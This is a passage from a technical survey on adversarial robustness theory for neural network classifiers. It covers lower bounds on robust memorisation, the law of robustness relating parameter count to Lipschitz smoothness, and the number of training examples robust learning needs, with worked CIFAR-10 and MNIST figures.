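These figures are for the hardest dataset of that size, and photographs are not distributed like points on coordinate axes. The figures also assume fully connected layers. A convolutional layer applies the same filters at every position, so 16 filters of 3 × 3 pixels produce 16,384 values from a CIFAR-10 image using only 432 weights. It easily meets the width requirement without the millions of weights in the table.

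Kim and colleagues give a second lower bound, √(N/(1 − ρ²)) up to a constant, which comes from the VC dimension. We take k axis points with arbitrary labels, where k is 1/(1 − ρ²) rounded down. We then place a positive training point at the corner whose coordinates are +1 for the positive axis points and −1 for the others, and a negative training point at the opposite corner. Half the distance between the corners is √k, so the ball around each has radius ρ√k, which is at least √(k − 1). Each axis point is √(k − 1) from the corner with its label, so it lies in that corner's ball. A network that robustly memorises the two training points must therefore label all k axis points correctly. With N/2 separate pairs, a class of networks that can robustly memorise any N points shatters about kN/2 points. At ρ = 0.9, k is 5, and the resulting bound for CIFAR-10 is only about 500 parameters, far below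 the millions in the table. This bound is the stronger of the two when the data have few dimensions and very many points.

The law of robustness links parameter count to the smoothness of the network's output, which this kind of counting does not involve. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) extends that law to classifiers.

### The jump in the ℓ∞ norm

The bounds above use straight-line distance, but most experiments use ℓ∞. For ρ up to 1/2, Kim and colleagues' lower bound on the width is the same in both norms. For larger ρ, the ℓ∞ bound jumps to min(N − 1, d), with no factor of ρ².

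The same dataset shows why the first layer needs at least d units when ρ is above 1/2. With fewer units, its null space contains a nonzero vector. Multiplying this vector by a suitable constant makes the coordinate with the largest absolute value equal to 1/2. Every other coordinate then lies between −1/2 and 1/2, so the vector is within 1/2 of the corresponding axis point in the ℓ∞ norm. But the null space has to stay at least ρ away from that point, which is impossible if ρ is above 1/2. Egosi and colleagues show that a width of d + 4 is enough in this norm, so the required width is known almost exactly for large ρ.

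The bound on the hardest dataset is about 260 units at the ratio measured for CIFAR-10, and the full 3,072 at SVHN's ratio of 0.66.

### From training images to new ones

Real networks come fairly close to robust memorisation. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with ten-step PGD. Under this attack, the network classified about 93% of the training images correctly but only 43.5% of the test images. It was clearly large enough to fit most of the training set robustly, and its main failure was in generalising to new images.

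Difficulty fitting perturbed copies of the training set can still predict failure on perturbed new data when training ignores perturbations. Yu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability*, consider two-layer networks that minimise the ordinary loss. Suppose that a network of some width can fit the training set with a comfortable margin, but no network of that width can do so once suitably perturbed copies are added. They prove that the trained network's robust accuracy then has an upper limit below 100%, even if the trained network is wider. Their explanation is that minimising the ordinary loss favours simple features that fit the data easily over complex robust ones. The theorem does not cover adversarial training, which includes perturbed copies in the training data.

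Li and colleagues' main theorem is more general because it applies to every network of a given size, however it was trained. They first assumed only that the classes are some distance apart, but a network may then need exponentially many parameters even for ordinary accuracy. Ordinary networks of practical size classify photographs well, so this assumption must leave out something important about photographs. Li and colleagues therefore added the much stronger assumption that a flat boundary separates the two classes. An efficient algorithm can then learn an accurate linear classifier from a number of examples proportional to d.

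Even so, robustness can require a number of parameters exponential in d, however small ρ is. Let g be the smallest distance between the two classes, with all coordinates between 0 and 1. For any ρ between 0 and 1, Li and colleagues construct two linearly separable classes on which every ReLU network with fewer than about (1/g)^((d−1)/6) parameters has a robust error above a fixed constant. This holds for the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, and for any distribution that gives non-negligible weight to every part of the data.

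### The VC-dimension argument

The proof turns robust classification into the task of storing an arbitrary table of labels. In the ℓ∞ case it goes as follows:

1. Take the flat surface on which the last coordinate equals 1/2, and place a grid on it with K points along each of the other d − 1 directions, where K is 1/g rounded down. The grid has K^(d−1) points, and neighbouring points are at least g apart.
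2. Give every grid point a positive or negative label, in any pattern. Raise the positive points very slightly above the surface and lower the negative ones by the same amount. The last coordinate alone now reveals the label, so a linear classifier makes no errors.
3. Let the adversary push every point back onto the surface. The last coordinate is now 1/2 for all of them, and a robust classifier must recover each label from the point's position in the grid.
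4. Suppose that M parameters are enough for perfect robustness whatever the pattern of labels. Networks with M parameters come in many shapes, but a single larger network with about M³ parameters contains them all as special cases. This larger network can produce every possible labelling of the grid, so its VC dimension is at least K^(d−1).
5. The VC dimension of a ReLU network is at most about the square of its number of parameters, which here is M⁶. So M must be at least about K^((d−1)/6).

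With K = 4 and d = 3, the grid has 16 points and 65,536 possible labellings, which a small network can handle. CIFAR-10's gap of 0.212 also gives K = 4, but in 3,072 dimensions the bound is about 10^308 parameters.

Step 4 assumes perfect robustness, but the theorem allows some errors. A network that may be wrong on 10% of the grid need not reproduce its labelling exactly, so the VC dimension does not follow directly. Li and colleagues instead count the labellings of subsets that contain half of the grid points. Each network still labels many such subsets without error, and averaging over all of these subsets shows that at least one receives more than 1.26^(K^(d−1)) different labellings. A class with a small VC dimension cannot produce that many, so the VC dimension must be at least 5% of the number of grid points, and the bound on M remains exponential.

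As in Nakkiran's exponential example, the adversary erases the coordinate that reveals the label, so the classifier must compute an arbitrary function, but Li and colleagues bound the number of parameters instead of the running time. Their bound applies to any type of model whose VC dimension is at most polynomial in the number of parameters, which includes ensembles of ReLU networks if we count every member's parameters.

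### Existence and size

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* appears to reach the opposite conclusion. From its existence proof for well-separated classes, it infers that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy comes from current training methods. For two classes whose closest points are 2r apart, the classifier in the proof takes the sign of

f(x) = (distance from x to the negative class − distance from x to the positive class) / 2r

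The function has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r, and its absolute value is at least 1 at every point of a class, so perturbing such a point by less than r cannot change the function's sign.

Li and colleagues accept this argument and use a version of it. Their grid points also belong to well-separated classes, so a perfect robust classifier exists for them, but it has to contain the whole table of labels. In general, a function with Lipschitz constant 1/r can change substantially over a distance of r. A network that approximates it may need separate information about every cell of side r, and the d-dimensional unit cube contains about (1/r)^d such cells. Li and colleagues' general construction for any two separated classes has a size of this order. For the distances in CIFAR-10, it would need more than 10^3,400 parameters. Morris and colleagues' bound on the accuracy lost to robustness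 also gives no information about network size, because it allows any classifier.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* also presents proof-of-concept networks that are both accurate and robust on some of the image datasets. But any benchmark is a finite set of images. CIFAR-10 has 60,000, for which Nd is about 184 million. By Li and colleagues' theorem on training sets, a network of this size, up to constants and logarithmic factors, could robustly classify every one of them in a two-class task such as dog or not dog, provided that test images of different classes are about as far apart as the training images. Its robust error on the benchmark would be zero, but it would amount to a lookup table, and nobody could construct it without the test labels.

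### Do the bounds describe photographs?

The exponential bound applies to the worst case, where the data fill a grid in every direction and the labels follow no pattern. Li and colleagues caution, after their theorem on separated classes, that real datasets may have further structure that makes robust classification possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) raises the same doubt about a related geometric argument, which holds that even a small set of errors on a high-dimensional sphere lies close to most other points. Real images are not spread evenly over a sphere and may lie near a surface of far fewer dimensions.

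In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) estimated how many dimensions the region of images that a network confidently assigns to a class has. They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until a standard network assigned the image to one class with over 90% confidence. The resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions. By comparison, images from a single CIFAR-10 class vary mainly in about 10 directions according to one method, and have about 20 degrees of freedom according to another. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions tended to be more robust. A robust network therefore seems to need to exclude a vast number of images that look like nothing to a person, but the number of parameters this takes can't be determined from the correlation.

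Li and colleagues prove a version of their theorem for data on a k-dimensional surface, or manifold. The sufficient number of parameters is then exponential in k rather than d, apart from a logarithmic factor in the exponent, and the necessary number is also exponential in k. However, the sufficient number assumes an adversary who can only move an image to another point on the manifold. If the manifold consists of natural images, this assumption excludes the usual attacks, which add patterns that no camera would produce.

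Neither bound is informative at the scale of CIFAR-10. The lower bound is a constant times (g · √(d/k))^(−k/2). With g = 0.212, d = 3,072 and k = 20, this is a constant times 2.6^(−10), which is far below one. The lower bound is informative only if the classes are closer together than √(k/d), which is 0.08 here. The upper bound is at least 10^57, even without the logarithmic factor in its exponent. The theorem therefore leaves open whether a robust network for these images can be small or must be too large to build.

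Li and colleagues nevertheless conjecture that poor robust accuracy on test data comes from the limited expressive power of practical models and not from the training algorithms. Results in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* count against ruling out the training algorithms. The paper added dropout to several robust training methods without enlarging the networks. Dropout randomly switches off units during training. With TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises changes in the output near each training image, dropout raised robust accuracy under ten-step PGD from 48.6% to 52.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 58.1% to 63.2% on SVHN. With standard adversarial training, it helped on SVHN but not on CIFAR-10. The exact gains are uncertain because PGD overestimates robust accuracy. If they are real, the original networks had enough parameters to be more robust than their training made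 them.

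## Model size and smoothness: the law of robustness

Robust memorisation constrains a network only near its training points. Another approach asks how smooth the whole function can be, as measured by its Lipschitz constant L. If a network outputs +1 or −1 at the training points, it is robust there to perturbations shorter than 1/L. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that this smoothness takes many parameters. Suppose a model with p parameters fits n noisy examples of dimension d so closely that it must have fitted some of the noise. Then, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

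L ≥ √(nd/p)

About n parameters can be enough to fit the labels, but keeping L constant as d grows takes about nd.

For CIFAR-10, the formula gives L = 55 for a model with 50,000 parameters, 10 for one with 1.5 million and 1 for one with 154 million. The formula assumes inputs scaled to a length of about 1, so L = 1 protects against perturbations of the same length as the input. If the adversary's perturbations have length at most ε, L = 1/ε is enough, and the required number of parameters falls from nd to about ndε², which is one hundredth of nd at ε = 0.1.

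### The two-layer conjecture

The law began as a conjecture in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj, 2020). For n random points on the unit sphere in d dimensions, with random labels of ±1, the conjecture is that any two-layer network with k neurons that fits the labels has a Lipschitz constant L ≥ c√(n/k), for some constant c. Each neuron has about d weights, so the number of parameters p is about kd, and √(n/k) is about √(nd/p). One neuron for every d points is enough to fit the labels, but a smooth fit would need about one neuron per point.

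One neuron per point is also enough. The neuron 10 · ReLU(x_i · x − 0.9) outputs 1 at the training point x_i and 0 on the sphere outside a small cap around x_i. In high dimensions the caps around different training points do not overlap, so multiplying each neuron by its point's label and summing the results gives a function that fits all the data with L at most 10.

Bubeck and colleagues proved the conjecture when n is about as large as d, and a weaker version that replaces L with a cruder quantity based on the norm of the weight matrix. They also trained networks on random data of increasing dimension. The steepest gradient they found stayed roughly constant with k = n, but grew roughly as √d with k = 10n/d.

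### What the theorem assumes

Bubeck and Sellke extended the law from two-layer networks to almost any model with adjustable parameters, under three assumptions.

The first is label noise. Let σ² be the average variance of the label y given the input x. No function can have an expected squared error below σ². A model fits below the noise level by a margin τ if its average squared error on the training set is at most σ² − τ. The full bound on L is then a constant times (τ/σ)√(nd/p). Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, cite an estimate that about 3.3% of the labels in the most-cited datasets are wrong. If this share of ±1 labels is flipped at random, the best possible prediction is ±0.934 and σ² is 0.128. A network that reproduces every training label has zero error, so it has memorised the flipped labels.

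The theorem would be false without noise, because the model class might contain the smooth function that generated the labels. The law also doesn't apply to a model whose training stops before the error falls below σ². Bubeck and Sellke connect this to experiments in which early stopping improved adversarially trained networks.

The second assumption, isoperimetry, is that smooth functions of a random input are nearly constant. For every function f with Lipschitz constant L, and every t,

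P( |f(x) − mean of f| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 · exp(−dt² / (2cL²))

where c is a constant that depends on the distribution. With d = 3,072, c = 1 and L = 1, the output differs from its mean by more than 0.1 on fewer than one input in two million. It can vary by as much as 1 on a substantial share of inputs only if L is around √d, or 55. Isoperimetry holds for Gaussian data and for uniform data on a sphere or cube. The theorem also allows mixtures of such distributions, for example one for each class.

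The third assumption is that the parameters have limited size and that the output varies smoothly with them. Without it, a single number could store a dataset in its digits. Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network with one parameter, which can be as large as 2^(2^d). With high probability, some value of this parameter fits at least three quarters of n random labels, for any n up to 2^d/100. The network's Lipschitz constant is at most a multiple of d^1.5, but the law with p = 1 would require about √(nd), which is exponential in d for the largest n.

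*A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves the 2020 conjecture for two-layer ReLU networks, up to a logarithmic factor, without limiting parameter size. Each ReLU unit bends the function along a flat surface, where the slope jumps. Bends along different surfaces cannot cancel, and no jump can exceed 2L. The same function can therefore be written with bounded weights, however large the original weights are, and the usual argument then applies. The proof covers every piecewise-linear activation. The conjecture is still open in general for smooth activations, as is the version without the logarithmic factor.

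Depth also weakens the law, because the output's sensitivity to a parameter can grow exponentially with the number of layers, D. The bound then becomes √(nd/(Dp)). This is one reason the law is compatible with very deep networks that memorise N points with about √N parameters. The factor D almost disappears if the product of the layers' norms grows only polynomially, which several training methods already encourage.

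### Why smooth functions cannot fit noise

The proof is easiest to follow when the labels are random, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the model must fit them exactly:

1. Fix one function f with Lipschitz constant L before drawing any data. Its mean is at least 1 away from either +1 or −1. By isoperimetry, f outputs that more distant label with probability at most 2 · exp(−d/(2cL²)).
2. About half of the n training points have that label. The points are independent, so the probability that f fits all of them is roughly exp(−nd/L²), leaving out constants in the exponent.
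3. The class contains infinitely many functions, but many are nearly identical. Place a fine grid over the p parameters. Because the output changes smoothly with the parameters, every function in the class is close to one on the grid. The number of grid functions is exponential in p, up to a logarithmic factor in the exponent.
4. The probability that at least one grid function fits the data is at most the number of functions times the probability for each, or about exp(p − nd/L²). This is tiny unless p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to L ≥ √(nd/p).

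With CIFAR-10's n and d, L = 10 and c = 1, the probability in step 1 is about 4 × 10^−7. About 25,000 points have the more distant label, so a fixed function fits them all with probability 10^−159,000. If the grid has 1,000 values per parameter, it contains 10^(3p) functions, and we can expect one of them to fit only if p is at least 53,000. The simplified formula gives 1.5 million, so the constants and logarithms it omits matter a great deal.

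When the fit is only approximate, the proof uses the noise z_i, which is label i minus its expected value. If a function's training error is τ below the noise level, the function must correlate with the noise, so the average of f(x_i) · z_i is at least τ/4. A smooth function equals its mean plus fluctuations of about L/√d. The mean adds almost nothing to this average because the noise averages out, and the fluctuations add about L/√(nd). Steps 3 and 4 then apply as before.

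This count still applies when a large network is trained and then compressed. If only s of the p parameters are nonzero, Bubeck and Sellke show that s replaces p, up to a factor of log p. An average of several networks is also one model, whose parameters are those of all its members.

### Why about nd parameters are enough

Bubeck and Sellke match the bound with a simple construction. It places a bump at every training point, with a height equal to the label, and adds the bumps. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are more than 1 apart, so bumps of radius 1/2 do not overlap. Each bump goes from ±1 to 0 over a distance of 1/2, which gives L = 2. Describing the function takes the d coordinates and the label of each point, or n(d + 1) numbers, the same as the training set.

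With fewer parameters, the model can first project the inputs onto p/n dimensions and store only the projected points. As in Kim and colleagues' constructions, the projection shrinks the distances between points, to about √(p/(nd)) of their original size. The bumps must narrow in proportion and so become steeper, which gives an L of about √(nd/p). This works down to about n log n parameters, so for such data the law describes the whole trade-off correctly, up to logarithmic factors.

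The law requires far more parameters than Li and colleagues' lower bound of √(Nd) for robust memorisation. Bubeck and Sellke point to an earlier theorem by Gao and colleagues (2019) that explains the difference. It shows that a class of functions that can robustly fit any labels on any n well-separated points has a VC dimension of at least about nd. Since the VC dimension of a deep ReLU network can be nearly the square of its number of parameters, the theorem implies only that such a network needs at least about √(nd) parameters.

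### Estimates for MNIST and ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with the sizes of robustly trained networks, in a discussion they call "highly speculative". They replaced d with an effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the data vary, because photographs do not fill all the dimensions of pixel space.

| | MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 60,000 | 14 million |
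| Numbers per image | 784 | about 200,000 |
| Effective dimension assumed | 15 to 150 | about 700 to 7,000 |
| Parameters predicted (nd) | 10^6 to 10^7 | 10^10 to 10^11 |
| Robustly trained networks by 2021 | 2 × 10^5 to 3 × 10^6 | 10^8 to 10^9 |

The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST networks jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. The law's prediction is somewhat too high, but closer than the classical rule of one parameter per example. For ImageNet, the law suggests that robust networks may not exist yet because nobody has trained one large enough.

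The ImageNet prediction depends heavily on the effective dimension. Bubeck and Sellke cite a published estimate of about 40, which would give 560 million parameters, well within the range of existing networks. They prefer a higher value, partly because data confined to a small region can behave as if they had more dimensions where isoperimetry is concerned. The number of images is also debatable. ImageNet has 14 million, but robust networks usually train on a standard subset of about 1.3 million, which would lower the prediction tenfold.

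Bubeck and Sellke list further mismatches. The law concerns straight-line distance, whereas the MNIST experiments used ℓ∞ perturbations. The noise level σ² of these datasets is unknown, so Bubeck and Sellke tentatively equate it with the standard error of a good model. The experiments also measured robust accuracy on new images, not L or training error.

The estimates omit constants that are very large in the proved theorem. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) restates the theorem with explicit constants. For a dataset of CIFAR-10's size, even with purely random labels, the restated theorem rules out L = 1 only for models with fewer than about 600 parameters. The law therefore describes how the required size grows with n and d, but its proof does not give a useful minimum for any particular image dataset.

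### Other data and other losses

Wu and colleagues removed the isoperimetry assumption and proved that L is at least about √(n/p) for any distribution of inputs within a bounded region. The factor of √d disappears because, without isoperimetry, a smooth function can vary by as much as L instead of L/√d. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable, because if all the inputs lie in a space of about log n dimensions, the bump construction needs only about n log n parameters, however many pixels the images have.

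They present this as confirming the 2020 conjecture for networks with bounded weights, but the conjecture counts neurons and their bound counts parameters. With about d parameters per neuron, their bound is weaker than the conjecture by a factor of √d. They also suggest that about n parameters may be enough for a smooth fit, since a network with a million parameters can robustly fit CIFAR-10. That is 20 parameters per training image, so nd would also be a million if the effective dimension were 20, which was one of the estimates for a single CIFAR-10 class. The observation therefore cannot distinguish the two laws.

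A second theorem by Wu and colleagues shows that L must be at least of order n^(1/d) for models of any size. As n grows, the points crowd together, and a function that fits their noisy labels must change quickly between neighbours. For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is 1.004, and the theorem's constants reduce the bound to about 0.001. The bound is informative only when n is exponential in d.

Peter studied distributions between these extremes, on which smooth functions concentrate around their means but with heavier tails than isoperimetry allows. The original bound still holds as long as p times a logarithmic factor is at most 61n. For larger models, the lower bound on L weakens to about n√d/p, and for some distributions a sufficiently large model attains this weaker bound. The number of parameters the theorem requires for a constant L then falls from nd to about n√d.

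Bubeck and Sellke proved the main theorem for squared error with a single output, while image classifiers usually minimise cross-entropy over several classes. Das, Batra and Srivastava (2024), in *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness for Bregman divergence losses*, extended the theorem to a family of losses that includes both. For all of these losses, the best prediction is the expected label given the input, so "below the noise level" keeps its meaning. The extension still requires isoperimetry, and for cross-entropy it also requires every label to have some minimum probability at every input. For example, a photograph of a frog must have some chance of being labelled "truck".

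With K classes, the general bound on L is smaller by a factor of K, which reduces the required number of parameters by a factor of K². That factor is 100 for CIFAR-10 and a million for ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes. Das and colleagues derive a stronger bound for cross-entropy.

### From a smooth fit to robust predictions on new data

A model can satisfy the law and still be useless on new inputs. The bump construction fits every training label with L = 2, but it outputs 0 at a new random point on the sphere because that point lies outside all the bumps. Li and colleagues' exponential lower bound shows that, for some distributions, good predictions on new data require far more than nd parameters.

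Enough parameters do not guarantee smoothness either. *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* (Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli, 2023) analyses two simplified models of neural networks trained in the ordinary way. Sensitivity here is the length of the gradient at a new input times the length of that input. The first model, random features, is a two-layer network whose first layer stays at its random initial values. For common activations such as tanh, its sensitivity is at least of order n^(1/6) however many neurons it has, provided that d is large enough relative to n. The second, the neural tangent kernel, approximates a network whose weights move only slightly during training. If its activation is even (the same at t and −t), its sensitivity falls in line with √(nd/p), so about nd parameters are enough for smoothness. The choice of model and activation can therefore determine whether extra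 parameters make a model smooth.

How closely a model should fit noisy labels is a separate question. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) compares the best achievable error under attack for estimators that fit the training data to different degrees. As the dataset grows, this error falls just as fast with mild fitting, but markedly more slowly with very close fitting. This is consistent with the idea that stopping training before the model fits the noise helps robustness.

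Bubeck and Sellke called the relation between training error, smoothness and robust error on new data a "fantastic open problem". More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, prove one connection for squared error. When an adversary can move inputs by up to ε, a model's average loss on new data is still at least σ², since no model can predict the noise. On the training data, smoothness limits the damage, and the loss under attack is at most (√(σ² − τ) + Lε)². The gap between the two is therefore at least

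σ² − (√(σ² − τ) + Lε)²

With 3.3% flipped labels, a perfect fit and Lε = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.118. This bound is largest at ε = 0, where it equals τ, the gap due to fitting noisy labels without any attack, so it cannot explain why networks generalise so much worse under attack than on unaltered images.

More and colleagues also derive lower bounds on L from this gap. The bound is again of order n^(1/d) for the whole class of smooth functions, and it also depends on ε for functions with a small robust loss. Neither bound involves p, so it remains open how a model's size affects its robust error on new data.

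## How many training examples robust learning needs

Adversarially trained networks are much more robust on their training images than on new ones. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task in which a shortage of training examples is enough to cause this gap. The task's robust classifier is linear, so a lack of capacity cannot be the cause there.

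### The Gaussian model

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is

x = yθ + σg

Here θ is a fixed vector unknown to the learner, and g is Gaussian noise with variance 1 in each of the d coordinates. The length of θ is √d, so a typical coordinate is about 1 in size. Schmidt and colleagues let the noise level σ grow in proportion to d^(1/4), which is about the most noise at which one example is enough for standard accuracy. The learner averages y_i · x_i over its n training examples to get a weight vector w, and labels a new input x by the sign of w · x.

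Suppose d = 3,072, σ = 4, and every coordinate of θ is +1 or −1. After one training example, each weight is the correct value plus noise with standard deviation 4, so it has the right sign only 60% of the time. The errors mostly cancel when the classifier adds up all the coordinates. The score y(w · x) averages 3,072 with a standard deviation of about 914, so the classifier mislabels fewer than one input in a thousand. Schmidt and colleagues' proof guarantees an error of at most 1% from one example if σ is at most d^(1/4)/(5√ln 100), which is 0.69 here. Direct calculation shows that the error stays within 1% for σ up to about 4.8.

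An adversary with an ℓ∞ budget of ε lowers the score by ε · Σ|w_i|. All the terms in this sum are positive, so the noise in the weights no longer cancels. With one example, |w_i| averages 3.29. At ε = 1/2 the adversary therefore removes about 1.65 per coordinate from a score that averages only 1 per coordinate. More examples reduce the noise in each weight to 4/√n, with these results for a typical training set:

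| Training examples | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 1/4 | Robust accuracy, ε = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | 72% | 2% |
| 2 | over 99.9% | 97% | 18% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 74% |
| 8 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99% |

The adversary loses its advantage once the noise in the weights, σ/√n, falls to about 1/ε. The number of examples, n, must therefore be proportional to ε²σ², and σ² grows as √d, where d is the number of dimensions. With 16 times as many dimensions and σ = 8, the learner would need about four times as many examples.

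Schmidt and colleagues prove that, for σ up to d^(1/4)/32, one example gives a robust error of at most 1% as long as ε is at most d^(−1/4)/4. For larger ε, up to 1/4, 64ε²√d examples are enough. In 3,072 dimensions, one example is enough up to ε = 0.034, and the formula gives 222 examples at ε = 1/4. Judging by the table, the constant of 64 is probably much larger than necessary.

### Why no learning method avoids the cost

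Replacing averaging with a better method would not remove the dependence on √d. To prove this, Schmidt and colleagues draw θ from a standard Gaussian distribution and consider what a learner with unlimited computation could infer about θ.

After n examples, the learner's best description of θ is a Gaussian centred on some vector μ, whose coordinates have a typical size of √(n/(σ² + n)). As far as the learner can tell, new positive examples are centred on μ and new negative examples on −μ, with the same spread. If no coordinate of μ is larger than ε, the adversary can subtract μ from every positive example and add it to every negative one. The two classes then look identical, and any classifier is wrong half the time on average. The expected robust error is therefore at least (1 − 1/d)/2 whenever

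n ≤ ε²σ² / (8 ln d)

The logarithm appears because even the largest of the d coordinates must be within ε. Apart from this factor, the upper and lower bounds both grow as ε²√d.

The lower bound is very weak at realistic sizes. For d = 3,072, σ = 4 and ε = 1/2, it is only 0.06 examples. If σ keeps growing as d^(1/4), the bound reaches one example only when d is about 2.7 million. It proves how the requirement grows, but can't be used to estimate how many images a particular dataset needs.

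The adversary in this proof needs to know the training data but not the classifier. The same shift reduces every model trained on those examples to guessing, and combining them into an ensemble does not help. Schmidt and colleagues suggest two reasons the bound might not apply to real images. The noise may be smaller relative to the signal, or the designer may build prior knowledge about θ into the model, as convolutional layers already do to some extent.

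### Binary inputs and thresholding

Schmidt and colleagues' Bernoulli model resembles Nakkiran's task with a hundred thousand weak clues, except that the learner doesn't know which class each clue's value indicates. Every coordinate of θ is +1 or −1, and each coordinate of the input equals yθ_i with probability 1/2 + τ and −yθ_i otherwise. With d = 3,072 and τ = 1/8, each coordinate is about as informative as one in the Gaussian example with σ = 4, and one training example again gives standard accuracy above 99.9%.

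A linear classifier that uses this example as its weights gets nearly every input wrong when the adversary has ε = 1/8. Two examples of the same class agree on only 53% of their coordinates, so the score averages 0.0625 per coordinate, and the adversary can lower that average to −0.0625.

More examples help, but every method that produces a linear classifier needs at least a constant times ε²d/ln d examples. Linear classifiers can only withstand small perturbations here, since all of them have a robust error of at least 1/6 once ε exceeds 3τ. One example is enough for standard accuracy when τ is about d^(−1/4). The relevant ε² then shrinks as 1/√d, so the number of examples needed for robustness grows roughly as √d, as in the Gaussian case.

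With thresholding, the same rounding step as in Nakkiran's task, one example is enough for a robust accuracy above 99.9% at any ε below 1.

The number of examples therefore depends on the model class as well as the task. For binary inputs, a learner limited to linear classifiers needs more data as the dimension d grows, while a learner with a rounding step needs one example. For Gaussian inputs, no model class reduces the number needed, because no model can recover the original values from the perturbed ones. A larger class does not necessarily reduce the number of examples. The rounding step does so because the designer builds it in, whereas a learner with a much richer class would have to discover it from data.

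### Experiments on images

Schmidt and colleagues began with a wide residual network, adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 at full size. It classified the training images almost perfectly even under attack, but its robust accuracy on test images was 47%, about 50 percentage points lower. Its standard test accuracy was about 87%. On MNIST, robust test accuracy was around 90%, close to robust training accuracy.

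They then trained convolutional networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Each subset had equal numbers of images from every class and contained all the smaller subsets. SVHN has more than 600,000 training images, enough to see where accuracy stops improving. For each subset size and test ε, they recorded the best accuracy under 20-step PGD across several training budgets and network sizes. Reaching a given robust accuracy took far more images than reaching the same standard accuracy. On SVHN, standard accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

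An experiment on MNIST tested the lesson of the Bernoulli model by replacing the network's first layer with a fixed thresholding layer. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and the modified network needed far fewer training images to become robust. The original network could have learned the same filters, so the change only reduced its capacity. On CIFAR-10, whose pixels take intermediate values, thresholding made no noticeable difference.

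These results are for convolutional networks trained with PGD. Another architecture might need fewer images, as one did on MNIST, so the experiments do not establish the minimum number of images each dataset requires.

### Uniform convergence for robust error

Theorists have also looked for guarantees that hold for any distribution of data. The usual tool is uniform convergence, which bounds the gap between training error and error on new data for every classifier in a class at once. The bound therefore applies to whichever of those classifiers training produces.

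One way to obtain such a bound uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit noise. Give each training example a random sign s_i, find the function in the class that correlates best with these signs, and average over all choices of signs:

R = (1/n) · E[ max over f of Σ s_i f(x_i) ]

Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, applied this to losses under attack. If losses lie between 0 and 1, then with probability 1 − δ every classifier satisfies

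robust loss on new data ≤ robust loss on training data + 2R̃ + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

where R̃ is the Rademacher complexity of the worst-case losses.

For linear classifiers, the worst-case score is y(w · x) − ε · Σ|w_i|. Yin and colleagues prove that if the weight vector has length at most W, the attack adds at most εW√(d/n) to the complexity of the scores, and that the total complexity is at least a constant times this amount. If W instead limits the sum of the absolute weights, the extra term is εW/√n, which does not depend on d. For 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and ε = 8/255, the two terms are 0.0078W and 0.00014W.

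Even the larger term is small compared with the ordinary complexity of the same class, which is about W times the typical input length divided by √n. For images with pixel values around 0.5, this is about 0.12W, so the attack adds only 6%. The length of such images also grows as √d, so the dimension term does not grow relative to the ordinary complexity at higher resolution.

Yin and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 1,000 MNIST images and found that the robust generalisation gap clearly grew as the dimension d rose from 196 to 784 and 3,136. They rescaled the pixels to keep each image's length constant, so quadrupling d halved the pixel values and made the same ε twice as large relative to them. In other experiments, penalising the sum of absolute weights reduced the gap for both linear classifiers and a four-layer network.

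The dimension term also depends on the norm that limits the adversary. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) extends the analysis to every ℓp norm. *Bridging the Gap* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives a version of the result in which the extra term is proportional to the larger of 1 and d^(1 − 1/p − 1/r), where d is the dimension, p is the norm for perturbations and r is the norm for weights. If both norms are Euclidean (p = r = 2), the exponent is zero and the extra term does not depend on the dimension.

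For neural networks, Yin and colleagues prove a lower bound on R̃ that contains ε√(d/n), whereas a known upper bound for ordinary training depends on d only logarithmically. The two bounds are not fully comparable, because the ordinary one holds only under an additional limit on the weight matrices.

### Counting robust mistakes

Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, adapted the VC dimension instead. Their adversarial VC dimension, D, is the largest number of labelled examples on which the class can produce every pattern of robust successes and failures. RERM then comes within η of the lowest robust error in the class, with probability 1 − δ, if the number of examples is at least a constant times

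(D · log(D/η) + log(1/δ)) / η²

For linear classifiers with a threshold in d dimensions, D is d + 1 under any ℓp perturbation, the same as the ordinary VC dimension. This is consistent with the Gaussian model because the bound covers the worst possible distribution, and the Gaussian model is an easy one. An adversary can raise the number of examples needed on an easy distribution from one to a multiple of √d without raising the worst case. In 3,072 dimensions, for example, D is 3,073 and √d is about 55.

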